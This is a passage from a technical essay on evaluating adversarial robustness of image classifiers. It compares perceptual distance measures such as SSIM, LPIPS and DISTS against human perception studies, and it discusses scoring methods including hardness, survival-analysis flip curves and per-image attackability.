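The score is how readily people notice the change, and an image belongs in the test only if people still give it the original label. An evaluator who reports only recognition will treat a digit covered in specks as almost unchanged. Reporting only whether people notice the change may mean counting a classifier's correct answers as errors, because the change may have altered the label people would give.

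### SSIM

When there are too many images to show people, a perceptual distance has to stand in. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images through a small window, for example 7 × 7 pixels, that slides across both of them. If x and y are the contents of the window in each image, a common form is

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

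Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_xy is the covariance between the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 when the two images are identical.

The variances in the denominator make SSIM depend on the background. Take noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 that leaves the average brightness the same. On a clear sky where brightness varies by only 0.01, and with the usual C₂ of 0.0009, the score is

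(2 × 0.0001 + 0.0009) / (0.0001 + 0.0026 + 0.0009) = 0.31

On gravel where brightness varies by 0.2, the same noise scores 0.97. SSIM thus captures the difference between sky and gravel that norms miss.

SSIM penalizes small shifts too heavily. If a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes shifts sideways by one pixel, every black stripe lands where a white one was. The covariance becomes negative and SSIM falls close to −1, the lowest possible score, although a person sees the same stripes. SSIM also gives an eye no more weight than a patch of fur with the same contrast. Sen and colleagues tested SSIM on their images with just noticeable changes and rejected it along with the norms.

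Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, got a more favourable result. They altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths, producing 360 images. Eighteen people viewed each altered image beside its original in a laboratory and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers compared the average ratings with 15 computed measures and three norms. SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.939 with the ratings, where 1 means that a measure puts the images in the same order as the viewers do. Most apparent distortion, the measure Dai and colleagues used to score their Saliency Attack, had the highest correlation, at 0.973.

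But L2 scored 0.958, so it ranked the images slightly better than SSIM did. Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for judging how visible a perturbation is. Their figures support this much more for L∞, which scored only 0.645, than for L2.

This result probably differs from that of Sen and colleagues because of the choice of images. All six attacks in the laboratory study follow gradients and tend to spread their changes over the picture, and their strengths ranged from invisible to severe. Almost any measure that grows with the noise will correctly rank different strengths of one kind of noise. Sen and colleagues held visibility constant and varied the pattern, which is a harder test. It is also more relevant here, because a saliency-guided attack can change a tight cluster of pixels for one classifier and scattered points for another, and the measure has to rank these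 correctly.

This may also explain why the visual saliency-based index, with a rank correlation of 0.955, did no better than L2. The index gives more weight to the parts of a picture that are likely to attract the eye, which makes little difference when the changes are spread over the whole picture. The weighting could matter more for an attack that changes a few chosen places, but none of the six attacks did that.

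### LPIPS

LPIPS uses the grids that a convolutional network's layers produce. At each position on a grid there is a list of numbers, one for each pattern that the layer detects. LPIPS scales every list to length 1, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results from several layers into one long vector φ. The distance between two images is

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

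Suppose a layer detects two patterns and its responses at one position are (3, 4), which scale to (0.6, 0.8). If an alteration doubles both responses to (6, 8), the scaled responses stay the same and the distance is zero. If it swaps them to (4, 3), the scaled responses become (0.8, 0.6), and the difference has length 0.28. LPIPS therefore responds more to changes in the mixture of patterns than to changes in their strength. If the grid has 100 positions and only this one changes, dividing by √100 reduces the difference to 0.028. A change confined to one spot therefore adds little to the distance, even if that spot is where people look.

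The original version of LPIPS also multiplies the numbers by weights fitted to human judgments. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS without those weights and tested how well it predicts whether people notice adversarial changes. Participants saw two images for a second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and then said whether the images were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The table shows how often people said "different" for each attack at three limits on its strength (2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for L∞).

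| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Small movements of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual gradient descent, limited by LPIPS | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian attack, limited by LPIPS | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People also said "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, so a figure of 7% is close to what guessing and inattention would produce. At 8/255, the standard L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, people noticed the change in more than a third of the pairs. The photographs were larger than CIFAR-10 images, and the attacks targeted adversarially trained classifiers, which may require more conspicuous changes.

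LPIPS predicted these percentages well. With AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, its average distance for each attack at each limit had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed. Even a network with random weights did better than L2. But averaging over many pairs removes most of the differences between individual images, so this correlation doesn't mean that LPIPS reliably predicts which of two altered photographs a person would notice first.

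Laidlaw and colleagues seem to contradict Sen and colleagues, who also tested distances inside a network and found them a very poor fit to human perception. On the macaw photograph, a just noticeable change to scattered red values had a distance of 1.8, while a just noticeable adversarial change had one of 13.6. However, Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, the network the attack targeted. An adversarial change disturbs its target's features by design, so its distance was large for reasons unrelated to human vision.

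LPIPS could have the same problem if the evaluator computes it from the classifier under test. Changes that fool the classifier would then tend to score as highly visible, and the classifier would look harder to fool than it is. The distances also would not be comparable between classifiers, because each would have its own scale. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances from AlexNet are typically about twice those from ResNet-50. An evaluator should use the same separate network for every classifier, and state which network that is and whether LPIPS uses the fitted weights.

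### DISTS

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses a network's features but compares statistics over the whole image instead of differences at each position. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, explain that it also changes how the network shrinks its grids. Many networks keep only the largest value in each small block, so a slight shift can abruptly change which value is kept. DISTS instead combines the values in each block into a local L2 norm, which changes more gradually. For each feature, it then compares the two images' average responses, which reflect texture, and measures how closely their responses vary together, which reflects structure.

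Because DISTS compares statistics that cover the whole image, it tolerates small shifts and the replacement of one patch of grass by another, both of which people tend to overlook. It may be less sensitive to a handful of altered pixels in a large photograph, since they hardly affect those statistics. Neither Fezza's nor Laidlaw's study of adversarial visibility included DISTS, so its main support comes from judgments of ordinary distortions.

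Ghildyal and Liu summarise those judgments, which come from a public collection. People saw a reference picture and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference. In 12,227 cases, everyone who judged the pictures made the same choice. LPIPS matched that choice in 92.4% of these cases, DISTS in 91.3%, SSIM in 80.8% and L2 in 79.7%, where guessing would give 50%. SSIM's advantage over L2 is again very small. The distortions included blurring and the output of image-enhancement programs, and most were much coarser than an adversarial perturbation.

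### Colour distances

Colour distances deal with a different problem, which is that equal steps in red, green and blue don't look equally large. A common one first converts each pixel to CIELAB, a colour space that describes it by its lightness L, its position a between green and red, and its position b between blue and yellow. Its designers chose these scales so that equal distances would look about equally different. The difference between two colours is then

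ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

For a mid-grey pixel with red, green and blue values of 128, adding 10 to the green value gives a ΔE of about 7.5, while adding 10 to the blue value gives about 5.8. Every norm gives both changes the same size. Later formulas correct CIELAB distances where they still match human vision poorly.

The usual score for a whole image is the average ΔE over its pixels. This average ignores how the changed pixels are arranged, so on a plain background, scattering the pixels of a compact mark doesn't change the score. A colour distance is most useful for attacks that shift the colours of large areas. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, recolouring was noticeably easier to see at the medium limit than any other attack.

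There is little evidence on how well colour distances predict whether people notice adversarial changes. In the closest comparison, Fezza and colleagues tested a similarity measure called FSIM with and without colour information and found rank correlations of 0.944 and 0.943. Colour added almost nothing for those attacks, but the result could differ for an attack that turns single pixels bright red or green.

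### Fooling the measures

To test how easily an attack can mislead these measures, Ghildyal and Liu started from cases in which a measure matched people's judgment of which of two pictures was closer to the reference. They then altered the closer picture slightly, trying to make the measure rate the other one as closer. In one test they used projected gradient descent and changed no value by more than about 4/255. In another they changed a single pixel of a 64 × 64 picture.

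| Measure | Agreed with unanimous viewers | Reversed by faint noise | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

Of the four measures, LPIPS matched human judgments most often but was also the easiest to fool. The researchers judged by eye that the alterations were too faint to change viewers' judgments, and did not test this with new viewers. A single changed pixel in such a small picture might sometimes be visible, but it could hardly outweigh the coarse distortions in the other picture, so the reversals are real errors.

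In these tests, a faint alteration produced a larger measured distance between two images than their appearance would suggest. An evaluator who used such a distance would overstate the visible change and make a classifier look more robust than it is. Muthukumar and colleagues warned of the opposite error, in which an attack finds large visible changes that produce only a small measured distance. The two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues limited by LPIPS may be an example. At the same medium limit, people noticed one attack 9% of the time and the other 27%. Part of that gap could arise because the less visible attack stayed below the limit.

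A simple precaution is to keep the scoring measure out of the search. An attack that chooses pixels only by their effect on the classifier isn't optimized to exploit the weaknesses of LPIPS. Some risk remains, because networks trained on similar photographs share some weaknesses. Ghildyal and Liu combined small movements of pixels with faint noise to mislead LPIPS with AlexNet, then tested the same pictures on other measures. The pictures reversed 28% of the correct judgments of LPIPS with a different network, 21% of those of DISTS and 16% of those of SSIM.

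The measures' errors overlap only partly, so it helps to report two measures of different kinds, such as LPIPS and SSIM. If both rank the classifiers in the same order, the ranking is less likely to result from a quirk of one measure. If they disagree, the evaluator needs human judgments to decide between the rankings. Agreement is weaker evidence when the changes fall on faces or eyes, because neither measure gives these areas extra weight.

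### How recent studies report visibility

In 2019, Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 measured perturbations with pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

Some recent work is more careful. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides 216,000 altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated images. It reports the mean and standard deviation of two perceptual measures for each L∞ budget.

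| Budget | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these changes imperceptible. They point out that a low LPIPS value supports a claim of low measured distortion but doesn't show that the change is invisible to people. At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is nearly as large as the average, so two pictures with the same budget can differ greatly in how much they have changed, which a single average per classifier would hide.

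Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, follow the older practice more closely. They attack commercial models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-6 Astra, with a budget of 16/255. The "Imperceptibility" column in their main results table contains only L1 and L2 norms. They also ran a small human study and report that their changes look comparable to those of M-Attack, the method they improve on, although theirs are 22% larger in average L2 norm.

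This kind of comparison shows that the new attack isn't conspicuously easier to see than the old one. It doesn't show that either is hard to see, because two attacks can look alike and both be obvious. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed 39% of L∞ changes at half this budget, though the pictures and attacks were different. To call a change imperceptible, researchers need to know how often people say they see it, and how often the same people say so when nothing has changed.

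### A minimal test with people

An evaluator can collect those two figures with a fairly small experiment. In the basic trial, a participant sees a pair of images and answers the question "Are these the same or different?" Some pairs contain an original and its altered version, while the others, perhaps half, contain the same unaltered image twice. If identical pairs are rare, participants may learn to answer "different" every time.

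The answers to identical pairs allow a correction for guessing. Let h be the share of altered pairs that people call different, and f the share of identical pairs. If people who see no change say "different" at the same rate f in both cases, the share who really noticed is

(h − f) / (1 − f)

With f at 4.1%, a raw figure of 39% becomes 36%, and one of 7% becomes 3%. Without the identical pairs, the evaluator could not tell whether the attack was barely visible or the participants were inattentive. The evaluator can also include a few obvious changes, like the sudden noise that Sen and colleagues used, to identify participants who are not looking at all.

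Results depend heavily on whether participants see the original. Fezza and colleagues placed it beside the altered image, Sen and colleagues let people return to it, and Papernot and colleagues did not show it. Showing the original gives people the best chance of finding a small change, so it is the strict test and the natural choice for a general score. But a reviewer who checks pictures submitted to a website usually has no original. To imitate that situation, the evaluator should show single images, again including unaltered ones, and ask whether someone has tampered with them. The two versions of the test measure different things, so their percentages should not be reported in the same table.

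Viewing conditions need to be the same for every classifier. Showing each image for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them, is a reasonable default because it allows comparison with the figures from Laidlaw and colleagues. Without the blank, the altered pixels would seem to flash, and people would spot changes that they could not find in two still pictures. Participants who can look for as long as they like will probably notice more. The images should also appear at full resolution, since shrinking a photograph to fit a phone screen can blur a one-pixel speck until it disappears. Sen and colleagues excluded phones for a similar reason.

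A separate group should do the recognition test. Some participants name the object in each altered image, shown alone, while others name it in the unaltered version to provide a baseline. Nobody should take both tests with the same photograph, because a person who has seen the original already knows what the object is.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose people notice the changes needed to fool one classifier 40% of the time, and those needed to fool another 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 385 independent answers per classifier. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, since some people are more observant than others. If each participant gives m answers per classifier and the correlation between those answers is r, the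 required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · r

If each person gives ten answers and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the test needs about 560 answers, or 56 people. Sen and colleagues had to exclude 38% of their participants. With the same exclusion rate, the evaluator would need to recruit about 90 people.

The test also needs a variety of photographs, because 560 answers about only three pictures would be weak evidence about any others. If five people judge each altered photograph, 560 answers cover 112 photographs per classifier. The test should use the same photographs for every classifier but show each participant only one altered version of each. Otherwise, a person who has found a speck on the cat's eye in one version will look there first in another.

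## Scoring a classifier and comparing it with others

Attacking one photograph shows whether the classifier's prediction flipped and how much the picture had visibly changed when the attack stopped. A score for the classifier has to combine these results over many photographs. Averaging the visible change over successful attacks leaves out the photographs that never flipped, and the success rate alone doesn't reflect how much change each flip took. Papernot and colleagues proposed a score that uses both, but it counts changed pixels instead of measuring visible change.

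### Hardness

Their score describes how hard it is to turn images of one class, the source s, into another class, the target t. They call it hardness:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate, the share of attempts that reached the target, and ε is the average percentage of pixels changed in the successful attempts. To obtain a range of success rates, they ran JSMA with nine different caps on the number of changed pixels. The lowest cap was 0.3% of the 784 pixels, which allows a single pair, and the highest was 38.3%, or 300 pixels. They made 9,000 attempts at each cap. Each cap k gives one point (τ_k, ε_k), and the sum of the areas between neighbouring points approximates the integral:

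H(s, t) ≈ Σ (τ_{k+1} − τ_k) · (ε_{k+1} + ε_k) / 2

For example, three caps might give success rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with average changes of 1%, 3% and 5%. The first step contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the second 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the hardness is 2.0.

JSMA failed most often when the target was a 1 or a 7, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy targets. As sources, 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, and 0, 2 and 8 were hard. Part of this pattern probably arises because the attack could only add white pixels, which can turn a 1 into an 8 but cannot remove the loops of an 8.

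Hardness is misleading when many attempts fail. Suppose a second pair of classes flips in only 20% of attempts, always after 10% of the pixels have changed, however high the cap. Its success rate never rises above 0.2, so every term in the sum is zero and the pair gets a hardness of zero, as if it were as easy as possible to flip. Starting the integral at a success rate of zero gives 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, the same score as the first pair, although four in five attempts on the second pair fail. If the first pair's integral also starts at zero, its score rises by up to 0.2, and the easier pair gets the higher hardness score.

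Hardness also understates how much change the later flips need, because ε is an average over all the successes so far. In the first pair, the average rises from 1% to 3% when another 40% of attempts succeed, so those attempts must have needed 4% on average. By the same reasoning, the last 30% needed 9% on average, but the sum never counts any flip at more than 5%.

A better score includes the failures. If the highest cap is 38.3%, the classifier withstood at least that much change from this attack in each failed attempt. Counting failures at the cap gives the first pair an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 38.3 = 8.3%, and the second 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 38.3 = 32.6%. The order is now right, but the averages depend on the cap, so an evaluator has to state it and use the same one for every classifier.

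### Predicting the score from the first saliency map

Measuring hardness takes thousands of attacks. Papernot and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that would predict it from the unaltered image, and settled on the adversarial distance:

A(X, t) = 1 − (1/M) · Σᵢ 1[Sᵢ(X, t) > 0]

X is the image, M is the number of pixels, and Sᵢ is pixel i's score in the adversarial saliency map for target t. The bracket equals 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. The adversarial distance, A, is the share of pixels without a positive score. If 196 of 784 pixels have positive scores, A is 0.75, and a value closer to 1 should mean an image that is harder to get misclassified as t. Their prose describes A as the share of non-zero entries, but the formula subtracts that share from 1. They averaged A over 1,000 digits, using pairs of pixels instead of single ones, and found that it followed the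 measured hardness of the class pairs well enough to be useful.

They then defined the robustness of a whole network F as the smallest adversarial distance over all images and targets:

R(F) = min A(X, t), taken over all X and t

Ten thousand digits with nine targets each give 90,000 distances, and R(F) is the smallest of them, so one unusual digit can determine the score. Adding images can lower the score but never raise it. Papernot and colleagues suggest using the average instead.

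An average would still ignore how strongly each pixel affects the output. A map with five very influential pixels gives a distance of 0.99, while a map with 400 weak ones gives 0.49, even if the first image's label would flip after two changes and the second's after fifty. A network whose gradients vanish has a blank map and gets the maximum distance of 1, whether or not it is hard to fool. One advantage of the adversarial distance over a confidence threshold is that halving every logit leaves it unchanged, because it depends only on the signs of the gradients. It takes little enough computation to use for choosing which images to examine first, but it can't replace the attack.

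### Flip curves

The flip curve F(v) is the fullest summary of the attacks. For each level of visible change v, it gives the share of images whose prediction has confidently flipped at or below that level. It resembles the robustness–perturbation curve of Scionis and colleagues turned upside down, with visible change in place of a norm.

When a comparison reports only one point on a curve, the choice of point can decide which classifier looks more robust. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that an L∞ limit of 0.3 favoured a well-known adversarially trained network, while a limit of 0.35 would have favoured one of their own. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that, for any two sets of limits with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers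 such that the first classifier is better at every limit in one set and worse at every limit in the other. Curves of visible change can cross in the same way.

The curve also has to account for failed attacks, which statisticians would call censored observations. In a medical trial, a patient who is alive when the study ends has survived for at least that long, and nobody knows how much longer they will live. Similarly, if the classifier's label for a photograph hasn't changed when the attack stops, this attack would need at least as much visible change as it has already made to change the label.

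Saliency-guided attacks can often fail to find an adversarial example. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compares attacks by the median size of the perturbation, but a saliency-map attack did not always find enough adversarial examples to compute an overall score. Schott and colleagues include failures in the median by counting them as infinitely large perturbations, and they count images that the network already misclassifies as perturbations of size zero. This works as long as more than half of the images end up misclassified. Otherwise, the evaluator can report only that the median is larger than the largest change tested.

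If every attack continues to the same level of visible change, the flip curve is a simple count. But attacks usually stop at a cap on the number of pixels, so they give up at different levels of visible change. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool of medical statistics, takes this into account. It estimates the share of images that have not yet flipped at v as

S(v) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over all levels vᵢ ≤ v at which an image flipped

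where dᵢ is the number of images that flipped at level vᵢ and nᵢ is the number still under attack just before it. The flip curve is then 1 − S(v).

In a hypothetical example, five photographs are attacked and scored with LPIPS. Three flip, at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and the attacks on the other two stop at 0.08 and 0.30 without a flip. At 0.05, one of five flips, so the share not flipped is 4/5. By 0.10, only three are still under attack and one flips, so the share falls to 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53. At 0.20, one of the remaining two flips, which leaves 0.27. The estimated share of flips by 0.20 is therefore 73%. Leaving out the two failed attacks would give 100%. Counting both photographs as not flipped by 0.20 would give 60%, even though the attack on one of them stopped at 0.08.

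The estimator assumes that a photograph whose attack stopped early would have behaved like the others. This is doubtful if attacks tend to stop early on one kind of picture, such as those with busy backgrounds. It is safer to let every attack run until it passes the same level of visible change, and to end the curve at that level. The perceptual distance should determine when the attack stops, but not which pixels it changes.

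To give a single number beside the curve, the evaluator can average the visible change over all photographs, counting each failure at the common limit. It also helps to compare two classifiers photograph by photograph and report how often each one needed more change. A photograph that flipped below the limit on only one classifier counts as needing more change on the other, and a photograph that flipped on neither counts as a tie. The curve also needs a margin of error. With 500 photographs, a flip share of 50% has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 4.4 percentage points, so a gap of two points between classifiers could easily be chance.

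Other researchers have used survival statistics for robustness. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies them to language models under attack and models the time T until a failure as

log T = μ + σ · e

where e is random variation, σ sets how large that variation is, and μ is a weighted sum of known properties. For images, visible change could take the place of time, and the properties could include which classifier the attack targeted and what the photograph looked like. If switching from classifier A to classifier B adds 0.2 to μ, then B typically needs exp(0.2), or 1.22, times as much visible change as A on photographs with the same properties. Such a model requires some idea of which properties make a photograph easy to attack.

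### Scores for images

Robustness scores usually describe classifiers, but images also differ in how easily an attack succeeds on them. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, define an image's attackability for one network by the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. In their main test, they call an image attackable if this perturbation is below 0.05 in L∞, and robust if it is above 0.39. An image is universally attackable if it is attackable for every network in a group.

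They trained a detector, now known as IAARS, to recognise attackable images without attacking them. Its small networks use the internal features of three image classifiers to estimate how likely an image is to be attackable. They tested it on new images and included a fourth classifier that was not used in training. The table compares it with a simpler method that uses the fourth classifier's own confidence. The figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a method finds more of the attackable images with fewer false alarms.

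| Images to find | Dataset | Using confidence | Using the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universally attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.682 |
| Universally attackable | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.831 |
| Universally robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.251 |
| Universally robust | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.565 |

Low confidence identified the fragile images almost as well as the detector did, but high confidence was nearly useless for finding the sturdy ones. Requiring a minimum starting confidence therefore doesn't ensure that the remaining images are equally fragile.

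Raina and Gales trained the detector on perturbations from a single gradient step across the whole image. They also compared how images rank by difficulty under this attack and others. For JSMA, the rank correlation with the single-step attack was roughly 0.84 to 0.91, depending on the network and dataset. An image that is hard to attack with faint changes everywhere therefore tends to be hard to attack through its most salient pixels.

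Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, measure vulnerability directly from the gradient, using the zero gradient percentage (ZGP). This is the share of entries in the loss gradient that are zero after clipping, which in practice means smaller than a set threshold. Images with a low ZGP are more vulnerable because more of their pixels can be used to change the output. Those with the lowest ZGP were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly chosen images. ZGP is similar to the adversarial distance, which also counts the pixels an attacker can't use.

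However, a fixed threshold makes ZGP sensitive to confidence. With the usual cross-entropy loss and two classes, the size of each gradient entry is proportional to 1 minus the confidence in the true class. Multiplying the logits to raise the confidence from 95% to 99.5% would make that difference ten times smaller and the gradient entries more than five times smaller. More entries would then fall below the threshold, although the classifier's decisions would be the same.

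In January 2026, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, introduced a measure that needs no gradients and no access to the classifier. Object Texture Intensity adds up the texture inside the object that the picture shows:

OTI(x) = ‖object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁ / (C · H · W)

The function object(x) is a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The term f ∗ x is the output of an edge filter run over the image, which is large where brightness changes sharply. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, leaving only texture on the object. C, H and W are the number of colour channels and the image's height and width. If an object covers 2,000 pixels of a 100 × 100 grey-scale image and its average edge value is 0.5, the OTI is 2,000 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.1. Shrinking the object to 500 pixels lowers the OTI to 0.025, and blurring the original object until its edge values halve lowers it to 0.05.

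An image with a low OTI should be easy to attack. Liang and colleagues ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by OTI and attacked the tenth with the lowest values. They made the perturbations on one network and tested whether these also fooled others. The table gives the average increase in success rate compared with attacks on randomly chosen photographs.

| Attack | Gain in percentage points |
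|---|---|
| Any wrong class, perturbations made on one network | 13.39 |
| A chosen wrong class | 6.79 |
| Any wrong class, perturbations made on several networks | 13.55 |
| Any wrong class, against adversarially trained networks | 12.24 |

The size of the object generally predicted success better than the texture of the whole picture, and combining the two worked best. Initial confidence is not enough to predict success. In one illustration, two photographs began with 96.8% and 98.4% confidence in the correct class. After the same attack, confidence was 0.26% for the first and 98.7% for the second.

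Most of these tests limited the L∞ size of the perturbation, and none used a saliency-guided attack. The results might not carry over to visible change, because a richly textured object seems to need more change before the prediction flips, but its texture also hides changes from viewers. A leopard could require twice as many altered pixels as a plain grey seal and still look less altered.

### How the choice of photographs shifts a score

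Some photographs are much easier to attack than others, so the mixture in the test set affects every classifier's score. For example, attacks that stay below some level of visible change might flip network A's label on 80% of photographs with small objects and 40% of those with large ones. Network B does worse on both, at 85% and 45%. If half of A's test photographs show small objects, its overall rate is 60%. If only a fifth of B's do, its overall rate is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 45% = 53%, so B wrongly appears harder to fool than A.

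Testing all the networks on the same photographs prevents this but creates a smaller problem. The photographs that every network labels confidently are likely to show large, clear objects, so all the scores will look better than they would on ordinary pictures. Adding one poor classifier would shrink the set of shared photographs further and could change the other networks' scores.

The evaluator should therefore publish the list of photographs and describe them with a measure that doesn't depend on any of the classifiers. OTI is suitable because it needs only the picture and an outline of the object. Separate flip curves for photographs with low, medium and high OTI would show whether a classifier is better on all of them or only on the easy ones. ZGP is less suitable if it comes from one of the classifiers under test, because the photographs with the lowest percentages would be the ones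 where that classifier is weak.

### Size of the change and overlap with human vision

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared 283 networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. They gave every network two scores. Perturbation tolerance is the average L2 size of the smallest perturbation they found that changed the prediction. Adversarial alignment measures whether the perturbation falls on the parts of the picture that people use to recognise the object.

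The second score uses human importance maps from ClickMe, which collected them for nearly 200,000 ImageNet images. The maps tend to highlight an animal's face, the front and wheels of a car, or an aeroplane's cockpit and wings. For each photograph, Linsley and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the ClickMe map and the perturbation, then averaged the results. A score of 1 would mean that the attack changed pixels exactly in order of their importance to people, and a negative score means that it tended to change the less important pixels more.

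Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have higher tolerance (rank correlation 0.70) and lower alignment (correlation −0.53). The most accurate network, a large vision transformer with 89.57% accuracy, tolerated about as much change as adversarially trained networks that were about 22 points less accurate. But its alignment was −0.15, so the successful perturbations lay mostly in the background. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38. In general, transformers needed larger perturbations to be fooled, while attacks on convolutional networks overlapped more with what people look at.

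Ranking by size alone would therefore put the recent networks far ahead, but many of them would be near the bottom if ranked by overlap. Linsley and colleagues argue that a robust network should do well on both. If an attack has to distort a monkey's face to succeed, people will notice and may also find the monkey harder to recognise, whereas they may see noise in the leaves behind the monkey and dismiss it.

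They didn't test this argument on viewers, so neither score measures visible change. Tolerance is a norm and has the same weaknesses as other norms. Overlap is closer to what matters to a viewer, and the experiment with the photograph of a cat supports using it, since people noticed changes around the eyes sooner than scattered ones. But people can also easily notice a bright speck on an unimportant patch of sky. An evaluator could report overlap and a measure of visibility separately, because multiplying them into one number would let a high value on one hide a low value on the other.

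### Training networks to look where people look

Linsley and colleagues also tested the neural harmonizer, a training method that pushes a network's saliency maps towards human importance maps. It minimises the sum

classification loss + λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖[z(Pᵢ(g))]⁺ − [z(Pᵢ(φ))]⁺‖₂ + λ₂ · Σ θ²

In the middle term, g is the network's saliency map for an image and φ is the ClickMe map. Pᵢ shrinks each map to one of several sizes, so the two must match in outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales a map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the values above average. The last term discourages large weights θ in the network, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

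They harmonised 14 networks, ten of which were variants of two designs. A harmonised ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, against 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonised network was 14 points more accurate on ImageNet. Attacks on harmonised networks overlapped more with the ClickMe maps than attacks on any other network did. These attacks often distorted an animal's face and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

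The higher overlap is partly a direct result of the training, because the harmonizer moves the network's gradients onto the regions that ClickMe players chose, the attack follows those gradients, and the score measures how well the attack matches ClickMe maps. The test photographs were not in the training set, so the networks had learned something general about where people look. The gain in tolerance is more surprising, because nothing in the training rewards it directly. All 14 networks were fairly small (69.3% to 78.6% accuracy), so it is unclear whether the most accurate networks would benefit as much.

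These comparisons relied on a weak attack. Linsley and colleagues used projected gradient descent with only three steps and searched for the smallest budget at which it succeeded. With so few steps, that budget can be a very loose upper bound on the change needed to fool a classifier. A bound that is looser for some designs than for others distorts the ranking. For example, if three steps work well on convolutional networks and badly on large transformers, the transformers will seem more tolerant than they are.

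To check this, they ran Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack on 100 of the networks with 100 photographs and report a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment. The finding about where attacks fall therefore seems more secure than the finding about their size. Differences in input size could also have contributed to the trend towards higher tolerance. The most accurate network takes images 336 pixels wide, while many others take 224, and changing every pixel by the same amount gives an L2 size 1.5 times as large on the wider image. But the trend also appeared with an L∞ attack, so image size is unlikely to explain all of it.

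In a later study, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) used a stronger attack to test whether networks that resemble human vision are harder to fool. They took the scores of 118 networks on 106 benchmarks, including comparisons with recordings from primate visual cortex and with people's answers in recognition tasks. They then measured the networks' robust accuracy with AutoAttack at three small L∞ budgets, the largest of them 1/255.

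Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained about 7% at the smallest budget and had no statistically significant effect at the other two. Some individual benchmarks predicted robust accuracy much better, especially those that measure how a network responds to texture or whether it classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. "Human-like" is therefore too broad to predict robustness, and an evaluator should specify which similarity they measured.

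Hoak and colleagues did not test harmonised networks or overlap with importance maps, so their results don't contradict those of Linsley and colleagues. But they do give a reason to be cautious about weak attacks. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven networks whose first stage is modelled on the visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them, and they suggest that earlier work may have overestimated how robust such networks are.

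### When people misread the picture too

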